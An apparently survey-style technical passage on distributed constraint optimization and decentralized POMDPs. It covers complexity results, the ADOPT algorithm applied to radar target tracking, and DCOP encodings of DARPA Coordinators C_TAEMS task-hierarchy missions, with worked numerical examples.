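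The value of one agent's policy also depends on the whole policy that each of the other agents follows. Suppose two transports keep watch and each notices a total loss with probability 0.9, independently of the other. If both follow the rule "go after seeing a loss", both will go in 81% of losses, and the team gives up two loads of cargo for one job. If only one of them may go, nobody goes in 10% of losses. Ideally, the second transport would go only when the first had missed the loss, but it does not know what the first one saw.

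Some structure can shrink the problem. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, consider teams with groups of interchangeable agents. Counting the agents in each group makes the model compact, but the policy space still explodes, so they count policies instead, which makes the problem tractable as the number of agents grows. For example, if six agents are interchangeable and it matters only how many follow each of the 128 policies, the 4.4 trillion joint policies reduce to about 6.9 billion. For sensor networks, researchers have also put the policies on a sparse constraint graph, so that each table covers only a few neighbours.

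### From NP-hard to NEXP-complete

An ordinary COP is NP-hard, but a proposed answer is easy to check by adding up its rewards from each table. Just writing down a joint policy for a Dec-POMDP can take exponential time, because there are so many histories. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of problems for which a guessed answer can be checked in exponential time. Complete problems are the hardest in their class.

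In proving that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, Bernstein and colleagues turned a tiling puzzle into a team problem. The puzzle is to cover an n × n grid with square tiles while following rules about which tiles may be next to or above one another. In the team version, each of two agents receives the location of a randomly chosen square, one binary digit at a time, without seeing the other's square. Each agent then names a tile for its square, and the team loses a point if the two choices could not belong to the same valid tiling. The agents can be sure to avoid the penalty only if their policies specify a valid tiling of the entire grid.

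On a grid with 1,024 squares on each side, picking the two squares at random takes only 40 steps, but each policy must contain a tile for each of the 1,048,576 squares. As the grid grows, a policy therefore becomes far larger than the description of the problem.

Therefore, no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. For COPs, researchers only suspect this, because nobody has proved that P and NP are different. Bernstein and colleagues expect any exact method for Dec-POMDPs to need doubly exponential time in the worst case. Their result assumes fewer time steps than states, so it does not depend on extremely long missions.

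To prove that fixing each role's behaviour does not make the problem easier, Nair and Tambe gave every action its own role, so that choosing a role at each step is the same as choosing an action.

### What communication changes

With a single agent, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and solving it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly in exponential time. A single agent can summarise its history as a belief state, which is a probability for each state of the world. A team member cannot do this in the same way, because its observations also depend on its teammates' actions, which it may not know. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the increase in complexity from PSPACE to NEXP to this lack of a shared belief state.

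Pynadath and Tambe worked out how the complexity depends on communication and on what the agents observe. In the table, "P" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

| | Every agent sees the whole state | The agents' observations together reveal the state | Even together, they do not reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Messages may have a cost | P | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
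| Free messages | P | P | PSPACE-complete |

The middle column shows that a team can have all the information it needs between its members and still face the hardest kind of problem. Bernstein and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a third agent that sees the whole state but can neither act nor communicate. The team's combined observations then reveal the whole state, but the two agents that act are no better off.

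Free messages solve this because the agents can share every observation. Pynadath and Tambe proved that no other communication scheme can do better. An agent that knows everything its teammates saw can work out what it would have known under any other scheme and choose the same action. Once everyone has the same information, the team can plan as if it were a single agent. The proof assumes that messages arrive instantly and without errors, that everyone knows this, and that an agent can send its entire observation.

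Communication can also change the best allocation. Suppose every transport in the invented mission keeps watch and notices a total loss with probability 0.5, independently of the others. With only one watcher, two scouts are best, with 3.19 expected arrivals. With free radio, the team learns of a loss if any transport notices it, and the transports can agree on which one will go. With one scout and five transports watching, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 0.97. The expected number of arrivals is then 3.47 with one scout and 3.35 with two, so the team now does better with one scout than with two.

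There is no such guarantee when messages have a cost. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding direct or indirect communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problems they studied. This fits the middle row of the table. If messages can have any cost, some problems will have costs so high that agents should never send a message, and those problems are as hard as if the agents could not send messages.

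Several recent papers study teams that can communicate only some of the time or are penalised for sending messages. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) proves that a Dec-POMDP with penalised messages is equivalent to a model in which agents are sometimes cut off from communication. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) makes planning tractable by keeping only a limited memory of the information all agents share. The resulting plan is approximate, and the method needs observations that are sufficiently informative about the state. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025) estimates how much the team loses because its members have different information. The team could use this estimate to decide when to send a message. The method did better than comparable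 planners in a simulated fire-detection task, but it has not yet been extended to larger groups.

Dividing a team into independent roles can lower the complexity of the problem even if the agents exchange no messages. *R-COM-MTDP* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2002) gives three conditions for this. Each agent's part of the world must depend only on its own actions, its observations must be independent of everyone else's, and the team's reward must be a sum of individual rewards. The problem then splits into single-agent problems, which are PSPACE-complete in general but solvable in polynomial time if each agent fully sees its own part of the world.

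The helicopter mission does not meet these conditions, because both a transport's safety and the value of its flight depend on the scouts. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that most real problems do not split exactly, so a designer who treats the roles as independent usually gets only an approximation.

### The case for leaving chance out

The complexity results concern the search for the best policy, so they do not justify a table that ignores crashes, although they are the usual argument for a simple model. A designer who fixes the replacement rule and enters expected values still has the same kind of COP, with different numbers and perhaps larger tables. Calculating those numbers takes extra work and can be slow, as it was for Nair and Tambe, but it does not require a search through every possible policy.

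A better argument for constraint models is that they exploit local interactions. Tambe and colleagues see this as the main strength of DCOPs in sensor networks, where each sensor needs to coordinate with only a few others. They also say that a DCOP cannot handle noisy sensor readings alone, and favour combining it with a POMDP. Whether interactions stay local when outcomes are uncertain depends on the problem. A faulty reading may affect only nearby sensors, but losing the last scout affects every transport.

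The probabilities may also be unknown. Nair and Tambe reply that rival methods have to model the problem too, even if they need no transition probabilities. Leaving out the crash rate amounts to assuming that every scout survives. In the invented mission without replacements, that assumption leads to choosing one scout, which gives 2.5 expected arrivals instead of the 3 expected with two. A rough estimate of the survival chance would have prevented this mistake, because two scouts are best whenever that chance is between about 0.23 and 0.75.

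Some methods need no probabilities. Fioretto and colleagues describe one called minimax regret, which chooses the assignment whose worst shortfall from the best possible result is smallest. If the survival chance in the invented mission could be anything from 0 to 1, one scout could fall short by up to 0.56 arrivals and two scouts by up to 1, so the method picks one scout. If the designer can rule out survival chances above 0.9, the worst shortfall for two scouts drops to 0.54 and the method picks two. The designer still has to set a range for the risk, and the chosen assignment can depend on that range.

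Finally, a team can leave failures out of its plan and solve the problem again when something goes wrong. A dynamic DCOP models this as a sequence of ordinary DCOPs in which the agents know the current problem but not the later ones. In the invented mission, if the transports notice every loss, starting with one scout and replacing it after a crash gives 3.5 expected arrivals, the most that any allocation in the table achieves. If they notice only 20% of losses, the same approach gives 2.7, because the team cannot respond to a loss it has not seen. Starting with two scouts then gives 3.075. This limit also matters when interpreting the evidence from disaster-response simulations.

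Solving again may also come too late to undo the first decision, since a helicopter that has left as a scout cannot go back for cargo. The survey by Fioretto and colleagues includes a dynamic DCOP by Petcu and Faltings that forbids some changes and penalises others. The penalty discourages changes to an earlier assignment, but agents still make that assignment without considering what may happen next. Nair and colleagues argued for taking later changes into account when the team first forms. For example, a sensor that switches targets may lose a few seconds of tracking, and a better first allocation could make the switch unnecessary.

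## Radar sensors tracking targets: tasks as variables

In the early 2000s, researchers at the University of Southern California used a DCOP to point real radars at a moving target. A separate program held the probabilities of where the target might be and rounded them off before passing them to the constraint solver.

In the system Modi describes, each radar is fixed in place and has three heads, each covering a 120-degree sector, but only one head can be on at a time. A radar measures a target's distance and speed, which gives only a rough location, so accurate tracking takes three radars with overlapping sectors. A radar that detects something can alert its neighbours, but a neighbour may have two sectors that overlap the area and have to try both. The radars communicate by short-range radio, which is slow and sometimes loses messages.

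### Nine radars, four targets

In Modi's example, nine radars form a three-by-three grid, with one target in each of its four square cells. The upper targets have weights of 50 and 70, and the lower targets have weights of 80 and 20. Only the four radars at the corners of a cell can track the target inside it, and three of them must do so. No radar can track two targets.

Three targets would need nine radars, but any three cells have only eight corners between them. The team can therefore track two targets at most. It should choose those with weights of 80 and 70, which means ignoring targets with a total weight of 70.

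*Applying Constraint Reasoning to Real-world Distributed Task Allocation* (Scerri, Modi and colleagues, 2002) represents every possible target as a variable with three values: allocated, ignored and not present. Ignoring a target adds a penalty equal to its weight, and the solver minimises the total penalty. An allocated target also needs specific radars to track it, so a related encoding by Modi lists every set of radars that would be enough. In the nine-radar example, each target has four such sets, because any three of its four radars will do. If all four targets are known to be present, each has five possible values (the four sets and "ignored"), which gives 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Only 39 of them avoid using a radar twice. Seven of these have the lowest total penalty, 70, and they differ only in which radars track the two chosen targets.

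Modi also tried making the radars the variables. His first version required every radar that could help with a target to do so. In the nine-radar grid, that would limit the team to one target, because all four cells share the central radar. His other version, the four-agent constraint described earlier, lets a radar stay out, with a penalty. With tasks as variables, the solver can assign three radars to a target and leave the fourth free.

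A target cannot run a program, so it cannot control its variable. Modi therefore gives a copy of the variable to each radar that might track the target, and requires all copies of that variable to have the same value. The example has 16 copies, four of them at the centre radar. Each constraint between radars covers only two copies, and each radar can check by itself that it has not been assigned to two targets.

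The variables stand for places, so when a target moves to the next cell, one task disappears and another appears. Modi could model this with constraints that switch on and off as radars detect targets, but only if there were enough radars for every target. For problems with too few radars, he had to assume that the tasks stayed the same, because no effective distributed algorithm yet existed for optimisation problems that change. The radar team had both too few radars and changing tasks.

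### Adding weights or ranking them

Hirayama and Yokoo (2000), in *An Approach to Over-constrained Distributed Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, offer an alternative to adding up the weights of ignored targets. They give each constraint an importance value and minimise the highest importance value among the violated constraints. In one example, six agents must each choose black or white, and linked agents must choose different colours. No choice of colours satisfies every constraint, but the agents can satisfy the remaining constraints after dropping those of importance 1.

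For the four targets, both rules give the same answer. If the team tracks the targets with weights of 80 and 70, the largest loss is 50, whereas any other pair leaves a loss of 70 or 80. The rules would differ if the team had to choose between one target of weight 80 and two of weight 50. Adding the weights favours the two smaller targets, because ignoring them would mean a total loss of 100. Ranking favours the large target, because the worst single loss is then only 50. A designer should use ranking only if no number of minor losses can outweigh a major one.

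Hirayama and Yokoo's agents solve a series of true-or-false problems, removing or adding one level of importance at a time. Modi objects that the agents must keep synchronising before they can change levels. His algorithm, ADOPT, works with the costs directly.

### How ADOPT works

Before ADOPT starts, the agents form a tree in which every agent except the root has one parent. Agents that share a constraint must be on the same path down from the root, so that separate branches can search independently. Every connected constraint graph can be arranged this way, if necessary as a single chain.

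Agents send their chosen values down the tree to their neighbours in the constraint graph. They send costs up only to their parents, so that no cost is counted twice. Each cost report gives a lower and an upper bound on the lowest total cost for the sender's part of the tree, and lists the values of higher agents on which those bounds depend. An agent switches to another value when that value has a smaller lower bound, without waiting for proof that its current value is bad.

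Modi works through an example with four agents, each choosing 0 or 1. Agent 1 is the root, agent 2 is its child, and agents 3 and 4 are the children of agent 2. There are constraints between agents 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, and 2 and 4. Each constraint costs 1 if both agents choose 0, 2 if they differ, and nothing if both choose 1. One possible run goes like this:

1. All four agents choose 0 and send this value down the tree.
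2. Agent 2 would pay 1 for keeping 0 and 2 for changing, so it keeps 0 and tells agent 1 that the cost is at least 1. It has no upper bound yet. Agents 3 and 4 report costs of exactly 2 and 1 to agent 2.
3. Agent 1 has a lower bound of 1 for the value 0. It has heard nothing about the value 1, so that lower bound is still 0. It switches to 1.
4. Agent 2 would now pay 2 for keeping 0 and nothing for choosing 1, so it switches too. It discards agent 3's report, which assumed that agent 1 had chosen 0.
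5. Agents 3 and 4 also settle on 1 and report costs of exactly 0.
6. Agent 2 passes on 0 as both its lower and its upper bound. Agent 1 now knows that no assignment can do better, and it tells the others to stop.

Because agents switch values early, they may have to return to values they abandoned. By then they have discarded the old cost reports to save memory. The parent still stores the total, however, and sends it to the child as an allowance. The child will not change its value again until its lower bound exceeds that allowance.

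A parent with two children does not store how the total was divided between them, so it has to guess. In an example from Modi and colleagues, a parent has an allowance of 11 and its own cost is 1, so it splits the remaining 10 equally between its children. When one child reports that its branch will cost at least 6, the parent gives that child 6 and the other 4.

The radar team used ADOPT-SC, a version that keeps the old reports. Its memory use grows exponentially in the worst case, but *Are multiagent algorithms relevant for real hardware?* (2003), a later paper on the same system, concludes that the gain in speed justified the extra memory use for the radars.

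### What the guarantee costs

Modi and colleagues proved that the lowest possible cost always lies between ADOPT's bounds, and that the algorithm eventually stops with an optimal assignment. Their proof assumes that every message arrives. Because radios lose messages, Modi added a timeout after which an agent resends its value and costs, and required agents to acknowledge the termination message. In tests with 8 to 12 agents, losing 20% of messages lengthened runs by 19% to 29%, but every run still found the best assignment.

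The main speed tests used graph colouring rather than radars and measured time in cycles. In each cycle, every agent reads its incoming messages and sends its replies. With 14 agents and twice as many constraints as agents, ADOPT needed about a hundredth as many cycles as synchronous branch and bound, an older method in which the agents take turns. With three times as many constraints as agents, it needed about a tenth as many. ADOPT solved the sparser problems with up to 40 agents. Radar networks are also sparse, so this is encouraging, but the worst-case time is still exponential.

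An ADOPT cycle can involve more work, so fewer cycles do not always mean less time. Modi compared ADOPT with a similar search in which only one agent acts at a time. By his calculations, ADOPT would be no faster if sending a message took about as long as checking a constraint, but much faster if it took a thousand times as long, provided the network could carry many messages at once. Slow radios therefore favour ADOPT only if distant pairs of radars can communicate at the same time.

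When there is too little time to find the best assignment, the user can set an error bound b. The root then accepts any complete assignment that costs at most b more than the best lower bound. Local search algorithms can't give as strong a guarantee. With b = 4 in the four-agent example, agent 1 keeps its value at step 3 instead of switching, and stops once agent 2 reports that leaving every agent at 0 would cost 4. The best assignment costs 0, so the error is the largest that the bound allows.

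The results were usually much better than that. With a bound of 3, ADOPT found the best assignment in 90% of the 25 test problems and came within 1 of it in the rest. In the denser colouring problems with 18 agents, a bound of 5 reduced the number of cycles 35-fold, to fewer than 200.

For the radars, b is measured in target weight. With a bound of 20, the team in the nine-radar example could track the targets of weight 80 and 50 and lose the one of weight 70, because the ignored weight would be 90 instead of 70. The version that Scerri and colleagues describe for the radars has a different setting, under which agents do not report small costs. This also saves time but gives up the guarantee.

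### Rounding off the doubt

ADOPT needs a list of the targets that are present, and the radars could not provide one with certainty. Scerri and colleagues therefore gave each agent a second program that keeps a probability for every possible target. It updates these probabilities with a version of Bayes' rule:

Pr(T | O) = Pr(O | T) × Pr(T) / Pr(O)

Here T means that the target is present, and O is a new observation, which may be a radar reading or a message from another radar. The program also takes into account how targets move, since a target that has left one cell is probably in the next.

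In the 2003 paper's figures for one sector of one radar, the strongest reading occurs 13% of the time when a target is in a certain place and 2% of the time overall. If the initial probability of a target there is 10%, that reading raises it to 0.13 × 0.1 / 0.02 = 65%.

The constraint solver never receives the 65%. It receives one of three labels:

| Probability | Label | What the solver does |
|---|---|---|
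| Below 0.2 | Not present | Assigns no radars |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Unknown | Goes along with what other agents report |
| Above 0.8 | Present | Assigns radars or ignores the target at a cost |

So even the strongest reading would leave this target "unknown". Both papers describe the choice of cut-offs as "somewhat arbitrary".

Rounding can also discard information about how the chances of a target in different places are related. Scerri and colleagues ran their system for several hours and compared the readings with the true positions of the targets. In one sector, the strongest reading meant a 42% chance of a target in one place and a 57% chance in another. It could be almost certain that one of the two places held a target, but taken alone, this reading would give the solver two separate unknowns. The weakest reading in the same sector left a 22% chance of a target in a third place, which would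 also be "unknown".

The labels also depend on a target's probability but not its weight. Suppose three radars can track either a target of weight 80 with a 70% chance of being there or one of weight 20 with a 90% chance. The expected weights are 56 and 18, so the first is the better choice. But if all three radars assign these probabilities, the solver will treat the first target as unknown and track the second.

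The designers could have put the expected weights into the cost tables, but each radar has its own probabilities, so the radars would have had to exchange them over a slow radio link and agree on the costs. Small changes in the probabilities would also have kept changing the problem while the agents were solving it. With labels, the solver may need to start again only when a probability crosses a cut-off.

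Scerri and colleagues made up for some of the lost information with rules outside the solver. If a radar is tracking a target while a more important one is unknown, it occasionally turns to the sector most likely to resolve that uncertainty. If the solver points the radar at an empty sector, the probability program takes control and searches for a target. These rules make the radars gather information but, unlike a later model for moving hidden targets, they do not calculate whether a look is worth the tracking time lost.

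Messages between the solvers provide further evidence, because an agent that assigns radars to a target must believe the target is there. The receiving agent can therefore raise its own probability. Scerri and colleagues reason that the sender's probability must be above the cut-off, though the receiver cannot tell whether it is 81% or 99%. However, an agent that has labelled a target "unknown" goes along with its neighbour's claim, so its reply may only repeat that claim. The neighbour cannot tell from the message whether the reply reflects a second sighting. Two radars could become more confident without either gaining new evidence.

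### Four radars and a toy train

Scerri and colleagues tested the approach with four radars arranged in a diamond in a small room, where the readings were very noisy. The target was a toy train on an oval track. The radars at the ends of the room could stay on one sector, but those at the sides had to switch between two to follow the train.

The hardware test did not use the full probability model, because the team lost access to the radars before finishing it. Instead, each agent interpreted a reading directly as "present" or "absent". If an agent had not checked a place for a certain time, it changed the label to "unknown" and then accepted other agents' reports. The test therefore cannot show how well the probabilities or the cut-offs worked.

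The researchers compared three methods:

- **Fixed sectors:** the radars never switched. The team chose two arrangements using its knowledge of the track.
- **Local sensing:** each radar changed sector whenever it failed to detect the train, without using messages from the others.
- **ADOPT-SC:** the radars coordinated through the constraint solver, with timeouts of 1, 2 or 5 seconds.

Each setting had three runs of 20 minutes. The score was the average number of measurements of the train, because a radar pointing the wrong way would take fewer.

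ADOPT-SC did best and local sensing did worst. A radar that relied only on its own sensing could waste a lot of time after a single false reading, while information from other radars made such errors less harmful. The timeout length also affected the score. Scerri and colleagues were unsure why, but suspected the train's speed was involved.

The advantage was moderate. The results chart runs from 1,350 to 1,750 measurements, so the best average was at most about 30% above the worst. Each setting was run three times, so small differences between the timeouts may be due to chance.

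The test also had only one target, so the radars never had to decide which target to ignore. That decision was the main reason for using constraint optimisation instead of true-or-false constraints. The better score seems to have come mostly from sharing information. Radars that shared their detections without a constraint solver might have done just as well with one train, but the researchers did not test this.

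The 2003 paper says the system was, to its authors' knowledge, the first successful use of distributed constraint reasoning on real hardware. The 2002 test supports a modest version of this claim, that the solver could run on real radars and help them follow a target despite false readings. Scerri and colleagues later put the full probability model into a simulator and found that agents could locate targets accurately despite heavy noise, but they called these results preliminary and gave no figures.

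## The DARPA Coordinators programme: task hierarchies with uncertain outcomes

In the missions of the Coordinators programme, one failed task could make the others worthless, unlike in the radar team's work, where each target was a separate job. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted software that would help units in the field change their plans when events disrupted those plans. Three research teams spent two years building competing systems, none of which used a DCOP, but researchers at Drexel University and the University of Delaware translated the same kind of mission into DCOPs.

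In independent tests of the three systems, the one based on Markov decision processes (MDPs) did worse than a simple program that added activities to the schedule at random, even though MDPs are the standard model of decisions with uncertain outcomes.

### A task tree with chance at the leaves

All the teams worked on missions written in the C_TAEMS language, which Maheswaran and Szekely (2008) define in *Criticality Metrics for Distributed Plan and Schedule Management*. A mission is a tree of tasks whose leaves, called methods, are the activities that agents carry out. Each method belongs to one agent. An agent can do only one method at a time and can try each method only once. A method may have a release time, before which it must not start, and a deadline. Its duration and its quality, a number for how much it achieves, are random, and the agent learns them only when the method ends. The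 quality is zero if the method fails, misses its deadline or stops early.

Every task above the leaves has a rule for combining the quality of its children:

| Rule | Quality of the task |
|---|---|
| sum | The total of its children |
| max | The best of its children |
| min | The worst of its children, so zero if any of them fails |
| sumand | The total, but zero if any child fails |
| syncsum | The total of the children that start at the earliest time any of them starts |

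The team's score is the quality of the root task when time runs out. Min and max alone could express the helicopter team's task hierarchy.

Links connect tasks in different parts of the tree. If one task enables another, the second produces no quality unless the first has already succeeded. If it disables another, the second produces no quality once the first has succeeded. Two weaker links, facilitates and hinders, change how long a method takes and how much quality it produces.

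Maheswaran and Szekely give an example with four agents, A to D, who must evaluate a computer system. The methods have the initials of their owners:

- Evaluate the system (sumand)
  - Analyse the experiments (min)
    - Run the experiments (max): A1 or B1
    - Analyse the results (sum): B2 or C1
  - Hold a review meeting (max)
    - Meet at 9 a.m. (syncsum): C2 and D1
    - Meet at 4 p.m. (syncsum): C3 and D2

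Running the experiments enables the analysis. The initial plan is A1, B2, C2 and D1. Then A's hardware fails, so B runs the experiments instead. They take longer than expected, so B can no longer finish the analysis in time. C can do the analysis faster but would miss the morning meeting, so C and D move the meeting to the afternoon. The team cannot succeed without all of these changes.

Suppose each method has a quality of 10. The initial plan is worth 30, with 10 from the analysis and 20 from the meeting. If A1 fails and nobody reacts, the score is zero, even if the meeting succeeds.

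Each agent knows only part of the tree, which consists of its own methods, the tasks above them, and any tasks or methods linked to these. It also gets its part of an initial schedule from a central program. Only the agent that carries out a method observes the result, although it may tell others. New tasks can arrive and deadlines can change during the mission, so even a perfect initial plan may need to change.

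### What averages do to a tree

The easiest way to turn such a mission into a COP is to remove the randomness first. In *Constraint Programming for Distributed Planning and Scheduling*, Gomes, van Hoeve and Selman (2006) replaced each random quality with its average and each random duration with its maximum, and ignored methods that could fail. Their solver ran on one computer and chose a method and a start time for each of the lowest-level tasks. It found the best schedule for 21 of 24 test problems, each in less than half a second, but reached the 300-second time limit on the other three.

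Using averages gives the correct expected total when qualities are summed, but not when they are combined by max or min or when one task enables another. Suppose that A1 and B1 each succeed 60% of the time, independently, and that both experiments can finish in time. Every success still has a quality of 10, and C is certain to be able to do the analysis and still attend the afternoon meeting.

| Plan | Score calculated from averages | True expected score |
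|---|---|---|
| A1 only | 26 | 18 |
| A1 and B1 | 26 | 25.2 |

With averages, each experiment has a quality of 6 and so does the better of the two, so the second experiment appears useless. The analysis task then gets 6 and the meeting adds 20. The team actually gets either 30 or nothing, and the second experiment raises its chance of success from 60% to 84%. Using averages leaves out the value of a backup, just as the proportional rewards in the helicopter COP left out the value of a second scout.

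A table of correct expected scores would avoid this mistake, but if the root of the tree is a min or a sumand, the table might have to cover every method.

A deterministic solver can still help evaluate other methods. Maheswaran and Szekely describe later work that removes the uncertainty from a mission, finds the best schedule, and averages the results over different possible outcomes. This gives an upper limit on what any team could achieve, because it assumes the agents know in advance what will happen.

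### Only the leaves as variables

Sultanik, Modi and Regli (2007), in *On Modeling Multiagent Task Scheduling as a Distributed Constraint Optimization Problem*, wrote a program that translates C_TAEMS missions into DCOPs automatically. Every method becomes a variable, and its values are the times at which it could start. Atlas and Decker, in *Task Scheduling using Constraint Optimization with Uncertainty*, a 2007 paper, describe the three kinds of constraint:

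- Two methods that belong to the same agent must not overlap.
- If a link connects two tasks, every method under the first has an ordering constraint with every method under the second.
- Leaving a method out of the schedule has a cost.

The inner tasks have no variables, so the COP does not represent the task tree, much as the helicopter COP does not represent the organisation hierarchy. The system-evaluation example would have eight variables. Five pairs of methods share an agent, and the enabling link produces four ordering constraints because it connects each of the two ways of running the experiments to each of the two ways of analysing the results. With M methods, the number of constraints can grow in proportion to M².

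This version treats all outcomes as certain and can handle only some of the quality rules. It handles sums easily because a DCOP already adds up its rewards. It can also handle a mission that uses only min or only max if the solver takes the minimum or maximum of the rewards instead of adding them. It cannot handle the evaluation example, which uses five different rules.

Start times create large domains, but many of the values are impossible. Suppose that two methods can each start at any time from 0 to 19. The first takes 5 time steps and enables the second, which takes 4 and has a deadline of 13. The second cannot start before time 5, because the first must finish, and it must start by time 9 to meet its deadline. The first must therefore start by time 4. Each method now has 5 possible start times instead of 20, which cuts the number of combinations from 400 to 25.

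Sultanik and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to remove values before the search began, which reduced the number of possible combinations by up to 96% on one set of problems. With the translation and the pruning together, they could solve up to 60% more problems optimally in a reasonable time. The 96% cut is less impressive than it looks, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of decisions. It leaves one combination in 25, while removing just five yes-or-no decisions would leave one in 32.

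Some exact algorithms could not solve large missions. Lass, Sultanik and Regli, in *Analyzing the Performance of Distributed Algorithms*, tried DPOP, the table-passing algorithm introduced with the three rescuers, on C_TAEMS problems using five networked tablet computers. It solved none of them. They think the problems had too many variables and values for the available memory. If each method has 50 possible start times, a table over four methods has 6.25 million entries, and a table over five has 312.5 million.

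### Adding the inner tasks

Atlas and Decker wanted to represent more of the quality rules without a huge table for each task. Their 2007 paper adds a variable for each task whose quality rule is min, max or syncsum, and connects that variable separately to each method below the task in the hierarchy.

For a syncsum task such as a meeting, the new variable is the shared start time. The team loses the quality of each method that does not start at that time. If the shared start time is 9, the team loses nothing when C and D both start then, but loses D's quality if D is late.

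For a min task, the new variable is true if the task succeeds and false otherwise. When it is true, hard constraints require every method to be in the schedule. When it is false, the team loses the lowest quality among the methods, which is what the task would have earned.

The extra variable makes the tables much smaller. Suppose a min task has three methods, each with 20 possible start times and the option of being left out. A single table over all three would have 21³ = 9,261 entries, while three tables that each connect one method to the true-or-false variable would have 126 in total.

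These encodings are correct only when the task's children are methods, so they do not cover a min task whose children are tasks, like "Analyse the experiments". Atlas and Decker's *A Distributed Constraint Optimization Approach for Coordination under Uncertainty*, a 2009 short paper, goes further by giving every task a variable. Depending on the quality rule, its value may show whether the task can start, whether it earns quality, and whether the team must or must not carry it out. Constraints between parents and children pass quality up the tree. A task also gets a variable for its end time if it, or a task above it, has an outgoing link.

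Keeping the tree is not enough to handle uncertain outcomes. The 2007 encoding for min depends on knowing which method will have the lowest quality, which nobody can know in advance if two methods can each produce either 0 or 10. The encoding for max has a similar limitation. Its extra variable selects one method whose quality will count, so a backup experiment adds nothing, even though it would help if the first experiment failed.

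### Constraints that return distributions

Atlas and Decker let a constraint return a list of possible values with their probabilities instead of a single number. An evaluation rule then turns the distribution for a whole schedule into one number, so the agents can compare schedules.

Their 2007 paper uses a method that produces a quality of 5 in 80% of cases, 10 in 10% and 100 in the remaining 10%. They evaluate it in three ways:

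- **Average:** 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 15.
- **Risk-averse:** average the square roots of the qualities, then square the result. This gives (0.8√5 + 0.1√10 + 0.1√100)² ≈ 9.64, because square roots reduce the influence of the rare 100.
- **Minimum confidence:** take the highest quality that the method reaches or exceeds with a given probability. This is 5 for a probability of 90%, 10 for 20% and 100 for 5%.

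The best plan can depend on the evaluation rule. Suppose that a risky plan earns either 0 or 64 and a safe plan earns either 16 or 36, each with a chance of 50%:

| Rule | Risky plan | Safe plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 32 | 26 |
| Risk-averse | 16 | 25 |

The risk-averse rule subtracts 16 from the average for the risky plan but only 1 from the average for the safe one. A team using only expected values would always choose the risky plan, so a team that wants to avoid bad results benefits from having the distributions too. However, the goal in the Coordinators programme was the highest expected quality, so the average is the right rule there, and a risk-averse team would give up some of its expected score.

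Risk aversion also makes the search harder, because agents cannot evaluate their own choices separately and add up the results. Suppose that two agents can each choose either the 5-10-100 method or one with a certain quality of 10. If each agent applies the risk-averse rule to its own options, it will prefer the certain 10 to the 5-10-100 method, which the rule values at 9.64, and together they will earn 20. But if both take the gamble and their results are independent, the total has a risk-averse value of about 21.89, so the rule should favour two gambles even though each agent on its own would reject one.

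The agents have to combine their distributions before applying the rule. Many DCOP algorithms compare partial schedules as they run, and Atlas and Decker acknowledged in 2007 that they had not yet found the right way to make these comparisons. Combining the distributions is also harder when outcomes depend on each other. If one method enables another, the second is worthless when the first fails, so treating them as independent gives the wrong distribution for the total.

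Even with a correct distribution, the solution is a single schedule, so if A1 fails, the team has to solve the problem again before B can step in.

### Searching by exchanging messages with neighbours

An exact search that takes minutes is too slow if the mission changes every second, so Atlas and Decker used local search, in which agents start with a complete schedule and try to improve it step by step. In simple versions, each agent sends its current value to its neighbours, works out which value would be best for it if theirs stayed the same, and decides whether to change. In the MGM algorithm, an agent changes only if it can gain more than any of its neighbours, while in DSA it changes with a certain probability.

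This can leave a team stuck. Suppose that C and D have agreed to meet at 9, for a reward of 20, but could earn 30 by meeting at 4. If either agent moves alone, the meeting fails and the reward drops to zero, so neither has a reason to move first.

In Atlas and Decker's distributed neighbour exchange algorithm (DNEA), agents exchange information about rewards as well as their current values. In the meeting example, C could report that the best joint result is 20 if D chooses 9 and 30 if D chooses 4. D could send the same information to C, and both would choose 4. Messages can also include rewards from more distant agents. In an example from the 2009 paper, agents A, B and C start with random values, and B's message to A includes rewards that B received from C. The three agents find the best assignment after one round.

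The work in each round stays manageable because an agent combines its own values with those of only one neighbour at a time. With ten neighbours and 50 values per variable, it considers at most 25,000 combinations, whereas a single table over ten such variables would have almost 10¹⁷ entries. However, DNEA only approximates the best choice for a neighbourhood. Unlike ADOPT, it cannot guarantee the best schedule or limit the error in advance.

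Atlas and Decker compared DNEA with MGM2 and DSA2, extensions of the local search algorithms MGM and DSA that let pairs of neighbours change together. After 100 rounds on a mission that did not change, DNEA had found better schedules. The test measured the estimated quality of the schedules, so it does not show how well the teams would cope with failures.

### The independent evaluation

The three DARPA systems had to cope with failures as they happened. They all began with the same central schedule but updated it in different ways.

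The **flexible-schedule system** gave each method a range of start times instead of a single fixed time. It used a simple temporal network, a graph of minimum and maximum delays between events, to work out which times were still possible. When a delay pushed a method outside its range, the system looked for a new schedule and compared the options by their expected outcomes.

The MDP system gave each agent a model of the situations it might face next. The agent calculated the best action for each situation and used negotiated commitments to coordinate with other agents.

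The **criticality system**, which Maheswaran and Szekely helped to build, made small changes to the schedule using simple measures that agents passed along the task tree. One measure estimates how likely the whole mission is to fail if a task fails. In the evaluation example, the mission needs a successful experiment, so running the experiments has a value of 1. Either A1 or B1 can provide one, so each has a value of 0.5. If A1 fails, the value for B1 rises to 1, and agent B learns that the mission now depends on B1. Another measure shows when further quality would be useless. If A1 succeeds and B1 would not improve the result, agent B can drop B1.

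The system used these measures to remove useless methods, replace a method with a similar one, or give an idle agent something to do. An added method had a lower priority than those in the original schedule, so the agent would abandon it if one of them needed to start.

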